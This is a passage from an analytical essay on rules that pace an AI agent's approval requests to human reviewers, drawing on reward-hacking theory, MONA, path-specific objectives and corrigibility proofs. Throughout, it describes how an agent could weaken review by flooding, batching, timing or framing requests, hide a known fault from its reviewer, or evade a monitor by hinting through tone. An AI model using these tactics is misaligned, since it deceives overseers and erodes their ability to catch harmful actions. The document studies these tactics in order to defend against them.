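Moving from a glance to a full check changes the agent's score by −7 on the harmful action and by 0 on the sound one. Frankel's condition fails here because it would require −7 to be at least 0. The agent therefore puts the worst action last.

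An agent with 400 actions could rank 399 of them perfectly and misplace only the one whose rank mattered most. A rule-maker who tested the ranking on a random sample would find it excellent. Frankel's results for large numbers of decisions also require that no single decision stays important as the number grows, so they don't cover a day's work dominated by one possible disaster.

Bergemann and colleagues' quota fails for the same reason. They allow an agent to want approvals as strongly as it likes, but they require the extra value it places on an approval to be the same for good and bad actions. An agent that especially wants one bad action approved will use one of its 90 approvals on it, leaving a sound action unapproved.

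Ball and Kattwinkel show that no quota can fix this. A desired rule has to be "cyclically monotone", meaning that the agent cannot raise its total by exchanging the treatments of different cases. Here the agent gains seven points by doing so. When the condition fails, no way of linking the agent's reports achieves the desired rule, even if there are many decisions and the agent can be paid. This result covers rules that depend on the agent's reports. Audits and independent sorting bring in other information, so they may still work when a ranking doesn't.

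### Charging for attention

Another approach is to make the agent pay for the reviewer's time. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed an "attention bond" for unwanted email. The recipient names a price, and a stranger has to deposit that amount before the message arrives. After reading it, the recipient keeps or returns the deposit.

A bond has an advantage over a flat fee because the recipient can return it. A flat fee stops every message whose sender gains less than the fee, including some that the recipient would have valued, and admits harmful messages whose senders gain more. For example, an agent may gain nothing by asking whether a deletion is safe, even though the answer matters greatly to the reviewer. With a bond, the agent can ask such a question and lose little if the reviewer returns it.

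Even with bonds, useless messages do not always cost their senders more. For message values spread evenly within each type, Loder and colleagues find that senders of bad messages pay more on average only if

E(r_G) − E(r_B) > s_G − s_B.

Here E(r_G) and E(r_B) are the average values of good and bad messages to the recipient, and s_G and s_B are the most that their senders can gain. If good senders gain far more than bad ones, a self-interested recipient will keep more of the good senders' money, because they are willing to pay. A reviewer who kept the bonds might therefore charge an honest agent with urgent work the most, so the bonds should go to someone else.

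The evidence that charges change behaviour comes from studying people. Loder and colleagues cite an experiment with email stamps, in which senders who had to pay sent fewer messages and chose them more carefully. Recipients did not treat postage as a sign that a message was valuable.

An AI agent has no money of its own, so the effect of charging it for questions to reviewers depends on the form of the charge. Subtracting points during training shapes the agent's habits, but may have no further effect once training ends. A limited allowance of review minutes matters for longer, because an agent that uses it up on trivial questions may be unable to finish its task. Billing the company that runs the agent gives the company a reason to choose an agent that asks less.

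Any of these charges can teach the agent not to ask for approval when it should, so a charge is safe only where someone other than the agent decides which actions need approval. Charging per request also encourages the agent to batch actions into fewer requests, so the charge should depend on how long a request takes to read. No charge will deter an agent that values one harmful action highly enough. If reviewers return the bond for useful requests, the agent may be able to get it back by making its requests pleasant to read rather than useful.

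### The rules compared

The table takes each rule alone and assumes that the agent does not break it openly.

| Rule | Flooding | Batching | Timing | Framing | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sorting | Partly, until the flood is large | Mostly blocks it | No effect | No effect | The sorter can see an action's real effects |
| Order and time set by someone else | No effect | No effect | Mostly blocks it, except for late requests | No effect | The work can wait |
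| Refusal as the default | Blocks it if reviewers let requests lapse | No effect | Blocks use of silence only | No effect | Stopping is safe |
| Limit on consequence per hour | Only with a minimum charge per item | Blocks it, including splitting | No effect | No effect | Someone else can estimate harm |
| Random audits | Only if total actions are limited | Partly | Partly | Partly, if auditors read the log | Bad actions recur |
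| Planted errors | Detect weak review | Detect weak review | Detect weak review | Detect some of it | Nobody can recognise the tests |
| Quotas and rankings | Limit claims of importance | Partly | No effect | Partly | The agent shares the rule-maker's ordering |
| Returnable charge | Mostly blocks it | Can make it worse | No effect | Can make it worse | The agent values what it pays with |

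## Whether any pacing rule works without an aligned agent

Each of the rules compared above depends on a condition that the agent may be able to undermine, such as a sorter that can see what an action does. A general argument suggests that no pacing rule can escape this problem:

1. A rule binds only what it measures.
2. The quality of review depends on more than that.
3. A capable agent with contrary aims will find compliant conduct that weakens review.
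4. So no pacing rule secures its purpose by itself.

The conclusion follows only if the agent can weaken review substantially. An agent that lowered the catch rate from 86% to 85% would satisfy premise 3, but the rule would still do nearly everything it was meant to do. The words "by itself" matter too, because a rule might work well when combined with some property of the agent that falls far short of full alignment.

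### What a rule can bind

An agent that places no value on obeying loses nothing by breaking a rule unseen, so the rule constrains it only where a breach would show. This answers an apparent objection to Premise 1, that a rule can forbid conduct nobody measures. For example, "Do not mislead reviewers" covers every request, including those nobody checks. Software can enforce some rules without anyone watching, for instance by blocking a command until a reviewer approves it, but it can block only what it recognises.

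The evidence for premise 2 is strong. Reviewers in Wen and colleagues' experiment spent as long on the answers after the model's training as before, but accepted many more wrong ones. A rule-maker might then measure more things, such as group sizes, the hour of each request and the facts it contains, but a theorem about reward functions gives reason to doubt that measuring most of what matters is enough.

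### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward with a proxy that stands in for it. A policy is a complete way of choosing actions, and J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the total rewards that policy π earns on average under the two. The pair is "hackable" on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

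J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such policies exist, a change that improves the proxy score can never lower the true one.

Their cleaning robot example translates easily to pacing. Suppose good review of a request needs enough time, a clear account of the action, and a chance to refuse before refusing becomes difficult. Each is worth one point if present and zero if absent. A rule that measures time and clarity is unhackable over the eight possible combinations, because a request that scores higher on those two never has fewer points in total. A rule that measures only time is hackable, because it ranks a request with time and nothing else (one point) above a request with clarity and a chance to refuse but too little time (two points).

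Now let the agent vary its conduct from one request to the next.

| | Enough time | Clear account | Chance to refuse | Average measured score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course A | 60% of requests | Never | Never | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Course B | 50% of requests | Never | 50% of requests | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Course A now scores higher than course B under the rule that measures time and clarity, although course B gives better review. Measuring only two of the three things was safe only while the agent had few options.

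The theorem generalises this. Call a reward trivial if it gives every policy the same score, and two rewards equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. If the agent can adjust its policy slightly in every direction, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent. This is because a policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Unless two sets of weights produce the same ranking, some small change in those frequencies will raise one score and lower the other. The result still holds among only the policies that score close to the best on the proxy.

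Most pacing rules are not rewards, though, because they only separate compliance from breach. A cap of 40 requests treats all compliant schedules alike, so in the theorem's terms it is trivial, and therefore unhackable, among those schedules. But something else ranks them, usually the credit the agent gets for approved work, and the theorem applies to that credit. If the agent can vary its compliant conduct freely, some change will earn it more credit and serve the rule's purpose less, unless all compliant conduct earns the same credit or the credit ranks that conduct exactly as the purpose would.

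The definition of hackability does not settle how large that change is or whether the agent will find it, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also covers cases that are no cause for concern, where some unlikely conduct would score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. For example, they remark that an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

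For a finite set of policies, they prove a more hopeful result, that every reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in the proof by adding a condition. If we plot each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, any two non-trivial rewards rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders. The corrected theorem still guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the rule-maker has chosen one.

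A pacing rule might work without an aligned agent if the agent has only a few options and a person can check them all. For example, a reviewer might let the agent choose among three fixed review plans after confirming that the plans that earn it more credit also produce better review. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses an even smaller set, containing only a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired proxy reward. It proves that the best policy under the repaired proxy is never worse than the reference policy by the true reward, so the repaired proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair on those two policies. An agent that writes its own requests and schedules them as it likes has far too many options for anyone to check this way.

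Checking a menu also requires predicting accurately how reviewers will respond. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies agents that have the right reward but a wrong model of the world, so that the model ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. Such reversals are almost unavoidable on large sets of policies, and the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy on a finite set do not guarantee a safe model. If real reviewers tire differently from the illustrative curve, a rule-maker who used the curve to compare three plans could easily pick the wrong one.

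Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting the possible policies or controlling how hard the system optimises. Independent sorting and fixed review hours limit the possible policies. So the theorem supports premises 1 and 2 for an agent with wide discretion, and it also suggests that taking discretion away is a better response than adding more measurements.

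### Blocking one strategy at a time

Premise 3 is a prediction about what an agent will do, so a theorem about rankings cannot settle it. Yudkowsky's idea of the nearest unblocked strategy, described in Arbital's article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, gives some reason to believe it. If a system judges X to be best and its designers add a penalty that rules out X, the next-best option may be the most similar one that escapes the penalty. In this way, a cap on requests leads the agent to submit bigger groups of actions, and a cap on group size leads it to write longer scripts. Similarly, after Williams and colleagues filtered out training conversations in which their model lied about bookings, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

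In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that more closely resembles a pacing rule. A language model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

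The model met the measured requirements while defeating their purpose, but the monitor may not have caused the evasion. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, the model still hid it. They think it was disinclined to mention nationality before this training. The experiment shows that a trained model can get around a check while complying with it, but not that penalizing mentions of nationality caused the model to do so.

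The best reply to premise 3 is that a rule-maker does not have to block every gaming strategy. She only has to ensure that each one is either beyond the agent's ability or worth less to it than honesty. Suppose honest conduct is worth 10 points to an agent, flooding 14, large groups 13 and waiting for a tired reviewer 9. If the rule-maker blocks only flooding, the agent turns to large groups. If she blocks both, the agent does best to be honest, even though it could still wait for the reviewer to tire.

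*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) discusses penalties for creating new agents that people cannot correct. The more performance an agent loses by respecting this prohibition, the more it will give up to avoid the penalty "on a technicality", and the more completely the designers have to list what they forbid. This applies to other rules too. In the earlier scoring example, burying four consequential actions gained the agent 0.7 points a day, so a workaround that loses it one point a day is not worth using. But an agent that values one harmful action at 100 points would accept that loss. Like random audits, a loss like this deters petty and repeated gaming better than a single attempt with a large gain.

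Limits on an agent's ability can keep it from gaming a pacing rule, but they may not last. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others in which optimising a flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings, so agents do not always exploit a gap between measure and purpose. They also describe cases where the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed as optimisation continued. A pacing rule that one model has followed for a year may therefore fail soon after a more capable model replaces it.

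Premise 3 is too strong if it means that every capable agent with contrary aims will defeat every rule. It is much more plausible if it is limited to agents with wide discretion, plenty of feedback from reviewers and a lot to gain. Training on approvals can also favour defeating a rule in an agent that has no contrary aims and no view about its reviewers.

### Honest conduct and successful concealment

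In 2022 Christiano gave a reason to hope that cooperative and uncooperative agents differ more sharply than this suggests. Suppose someone asks an AI system to clean their house, and it breaks a valuable vase. It could tell the owner, clear away the pieces without mentioning it, hide the evidence clumsily and deny knowing about it, or buy a matching vase and support the deception with elaborate lies. An owner who understood everything would like each option less than the one before, but an owner who noticed nothing wrong would rate the last one highest.

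Christiano expected that whenever people ask an AI system to keep them informed and in control, it could earn high ratings in two ways. It could do what they ask, or it could leave them with so little control that they can no longer notice or respond. If they lose only a little control, they notice and rate the system badly.

In the hospital example, suppose the agent has detected that 320 appointments failed to copy. It gets 8 points for reporting this, because the reviewer then postpones the shutdown. If it hides the problem, it gets 10 points when she doesn't find out and 0 when she does. Hiding the problem therefore scores higher on average only if it works more than 80% of the time. An agent that succeeds half the time averages 5 points, so training pushes it back towards honesty. If the agent instead loses 10 points when she finds out, it has to succeed more than 90% of the time. A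 pacing rule that gives reviewers time to find clumsy concealment therefore makes it harder for training to turn an honest agent into one that hides problems well.

Christiano himself doubted that developers could rely on the gap in training to make it hard for a system that starts on the honest side to cross to the other. He also didn't think anyone could yet define closeness between behaviours in a way that truly separates the two kinds, and he suggested that if they could, the problem would probably be solved. One person replied that training may work so well partly because it is good at getting past such barriers.

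Under a pacing rule, an agent may be able to drift from careful requests to a flood without ever passing through conduct that reviewers rate badly. Hiding a known fault is a distinct act that a reviewer can discover and punish, but nobody marks an agent down for sending slightly more requests than it needs to. On the illustrative curve, going from 40 items a day to 50 lowers the catch rate only from 86% to 80%, but every such increase gets more of the agent's bad actions approved. The rule-maker would have to make even a small increase lower the agent's score, for example by deducting points for every needless item.

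### A rule that states its purpose

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule, because drivers know what it requires before they set out. A duty to drive at a safe speed is a standard, because a court may have to decide afterwards whether a particular speed was safe on a wet road at night. The pacing requirements discussed so far are mostly rules. A pacing requirement could instead be a standard, such as "let reviewers understand what matters".

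The standard closes many loopholes. An agent that knowingly spreads four consequential actions among forty equal groups breaches it, even though the agent stays within the cap on requests. The rule-maker doesn't have to foresee the trick, so premise 1 is much weaker.

But someone has to judge whether the agent met the standard. The judge can take longer than the reviewer did, read the whole log and see how things turned out. A month after the hospital shuts down its old system, 320 patients have missed their appointments and the agent's omission is easy to spot, but the old system is already gone. Undetected harm may not prompt an inquiry, and an agent that misled the reviewer may also mislead the judge. If developers train the agent on the judge's verdicts, it learns to do what the judge accepts, so the verdict becomes another measured term that the agent can game.

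An unaligned agent might follow the standard when it expects a judge to check, because it cares about the verdict. To follow it reliably when no judge will look, the agent has to work out what the reviewer needs to know and then tell her, even when silence would get approval faster. A capable agent with contrary aims can also work out what she needs to know, and can use that understanding to decide what to leave out. An agent disposed to tell her anyway is already aligned with part of the rule's purpose.

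The agent doesn't have to share the hospital's other aims. It could be quite wrong about how to schedule patients and still report that 320 appointments are missing, and then the reviewer can correct it.

A requirement that refers to "what matters" is more demanding than it seems. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study agents that a person can shut down. They call the person vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, stopping the agent has a higher expected value than letting it continue. That value depends on what she truly wants, so an agent that had to ensure her vigilance exactly would need to know her true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that if designers had this function, they could build an agent to maximise it directly, and her instructions would be largely unnecessary.

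An approximate version is much less demanding. Christiano thought an ordinary human sense of what it means to be in control might be enough, even for very capable systems. The hospital could tell its agent that lost appointments, permanent deletions and messages to patients always matter, and that it should ask about doubtful cases. The agent still has to try to apply the list honestly, but it doesn't need a complete theory of what the hospital values.

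### Removing the gain from weak review

Having no incentive to influence the reviewer is a narrower property than alignment. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to train for it. The paper calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The method scores each action as if it had no effect on the delicate part, so the agent gains nothing by changing that part.

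In one example of a path-specific objective, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Under a path-specific objective, pushing earns nothing because the score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so the agent takes the long path.

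For pacing, the delicate part is the reviewer's attention. In the earlier scoring example, the agent gained by grouping consequential actions because the reviewer then spent less time on each. That gain disappears if the developer scores every action as though the reviewer had six minutes for it. To do this, the developer has to estimate what an attentive reviewer would have decided, perhaps by asking a rested colleague to re-examine a sample of requests.

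Developers would have to choose the starting assumption carefully. If someone else has already pushed the person into the river, the agent in the example takes the short path. Similarly, an agent with no reason to tire a reviewer may still gain by making a request when she is already tired. To remove that gain too, developers would have to score every request as if a rested reviewer had judged it.

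Removing an agent's incentive to influence people doesn't stop it from influencing them as a side effect. In a simulation of content recommendation, the path-specific method slowed the drift in users' preferences, but even random recommendations caused some drift. An agent indifferent to the reviewer's tiredness can still exhaust her with 400 requests, so it also needs a limit on how much it sends.

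### No long plans for approval

MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", removes the gain from preparing a later deception. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. MONA uses only

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work. In the terms of the earlier causal test, it has no incentive to control later states or later rewards.

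In one experiment, models wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. A model trained the ordinary way wrote easy tests and then poor programs. A model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on good tests that the researchers had held back. Both models received the same feedback at each step.

MONA applies most directly to flooding and timing, which usually take several steps. In the earlier flooding example, 360 harmless extra items raised a bad action's chance of getting through by 68 percentage points. Suppose the agent loses 0.001 points for each extra item and gains 1 point if the bad action is approved. Ordinary training favours the flood, because the agent gains an expected 0.68 points and loses only 0.36. Under MONA, the agent loses 0.001 points for each extra item and gets no credit at that step for the later approval. It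 also gets no credit at two o'clock for holding a request until five. The protection disappears if each approved item brings immediate credit, because the agent then gains from every harmless request as soon as it sends it.

MONA does much less to stop an agent from framing a single request to win approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to convince a human rater that its action will turn out well. They warn that this manipulation becomes more likely if the agent is allowed to explain an action before the rater scores it. Ten actions submitted at once also count as a single step. The researchers advise shrinking each step to the largest unit that overseers can evaluate accurately, so a pacing rule that limits the contents of a request would help MONA work.

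MONA has other limits. It removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model disposed to deceive for some other reason might still plan over many steps. When the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of an agent completed the task, the hacking returned, because approval now depended on outcomes. An agent trained with MONA also won't learn effective strategies that its overseers can't recognise as good. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

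Imperfect approval may also greatly reduce how much useful work an agent does. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined another of the original experiments, in which an agent could block a camera and collect its reward twice. In the original data, the agent did this in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and never under MONA with perfect approval. When Heath replaced perfect approval with a learned stand-in, the best version also showed no hacking, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The trials were small and used far less training than the original, so the agent may not have learned the task yet.

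### What formal corrigibility guarantees

Carey and Everitt's own proposal combines three conditions: the agent shuts down when asked, it ensures that the human is vigilant, and shutting it down does no harm on average. They prove that such an agent has a non-negative expected value for the human. In pacing, this means that the agent respects refusals, the reviewer refuses when she should given what she knows, and refusing is safe. The third condition excludes an agent that makes itself too harmful to stop, as the hospital agent did by waiting until the clinics had entered two weeks of bookings.

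The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because vigilance depends on what the reviewer knows. The earlier agent meets all three conditions, even though it got 47% of its bad actions approved by a reviewer who required 95% confidence. It stopped whenever she refused, and she lost nothing by refusing. After a favourable report, approving was worth exactly as much to her on average as refusing, so she was vigilant even when she approved. The agent's expected value to her was exactly zero. A rule-maker who wants reviewers to catch most bad actions needs more than these three conditions.

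Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate goals, weighted so that the earlier ones override the later ones.

| Goal, in order of priority | What it rewards | What it leaves open under a pacing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for the human before acting | Asking about everything |
| Access to the off switch | Keeping shutdown possible | Tiring the person who would use it |
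| Truthfulness | Making only true statements | Leaving out awkward facts |
| Low impact | Keeping future options open | Harm that the chosen measures of impact miss |
| Task | Doing the work | Whatever the task reward gets wrong |

Nayebi proves that, in a simplified model, an agent with these goals defers to the human, tells the truth and preserves the off switch. If the goals are learned, the probability of failure stays within a bound that depends on how accurate they are. Nayebi also proves that the human benefits, but that proof assumes she is vigilant, and her vigilance is what a pacing rule is supposed to protect. An agent that waits for approval before every action fully satisfies the first goal and can still overload its reviewer. The truthfulness goal requires only that each statement be true, so a report that "99.2% of appointments copied successfully" satisfies it.

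The model's meter for gradual loss of control could address this. Designers set how much each kind of action moves the meter, so they could count an extra request as a small loss if they knew how much it tired the reviewer. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, though checks over a limited period can be practical. Assuring corrigibility for one working day is therefore an easier problem than assuring it forever.

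Hudson's method makes an agent accept changes to its goals. It gives the agent the option to reject any change without penalty. It then scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent used that option, and adds a small bonus for accepting changes anyway. The agent has no reason to work to prevent a change, because its actions are already scored as if no change will happen. In two small simulated worlds, agents trained this way mostly accepted shutdowns and goal changes as intended.

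A developer could try the same idea on approvals by scoring each proposal as if the reviewer had approved it, with a bonus for obeying her actual answer. The agent would then gain nothing by flooding or flattering her, but it would also gain nothing by informing her, and it might carelessly propose bad actions. Hudson acknowledges that the method covers only obedience and relies on the agent's original goal to keep people informed and make shutdown safe. The method also does not strictly discourage interference that has no downside for the agent, so designers have to give interference a downside. Lasting harm can also occur before anyone sends a correction.

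None of these properties amounts to full alignment, and none is enough alone. An agent that gains nothing from weak review has one less motive for gaming, but the reviewer also depends on it to volunteer what she doesn't know to ask about. A pacing rule seems to depend most on the agent pointing out its consequential actions and its doubts about them, and accepting a refusal. Such an agent could be wrong about much else, because reviewers would have a good chance to correct it. As with rankings, though, good results on ordinary actions are little assurance that the agent will be open about its most harmful one.

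### When the agent is aligned but makes mistakes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt borrow a distinction from computing between safety and security. A website that makes people type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their code protects them from accidents, but it doesn't stop an intruder, who can type the same words. A pacing rule gives similar protection. It can help prevent mistakes by a well-meaning agent, such as deleting the wrong database, but its value against a determined agent is uncertain.

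Suppose an aligned agent takes four consequential actions a day and gets one in a hundred wrong. Without review, it makes a serious mistake every 25 working days on average. If it puts each action in its own request and the reviewer spends six minutes on each, catching 86.5% of the mistakes, one gets through about every 185 working days. If she has only 36 seconds for each action and catches 18%, one gets through about every 30. Even an aligned agent therefore needs a limit on what it sends her, because its good intentions don't give her more time to review.

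The agent's cooperation makes the limit work better. It can ask for approval while the reviewer is rested, mention the test it didn't run, and propose keeping the old appointment system until she has compared the records. She can also tell it something it couldn't have known, such as that the hospital changed its plans that morning. But an honest agent can mislead her by accident. If a bug in its comparison script hides the 320 missing appointments, it will report that everything was copied, and she may not find the mistake in six minutes of reading that report. She still needs a count from the old system that doesn't come from the agent's script.
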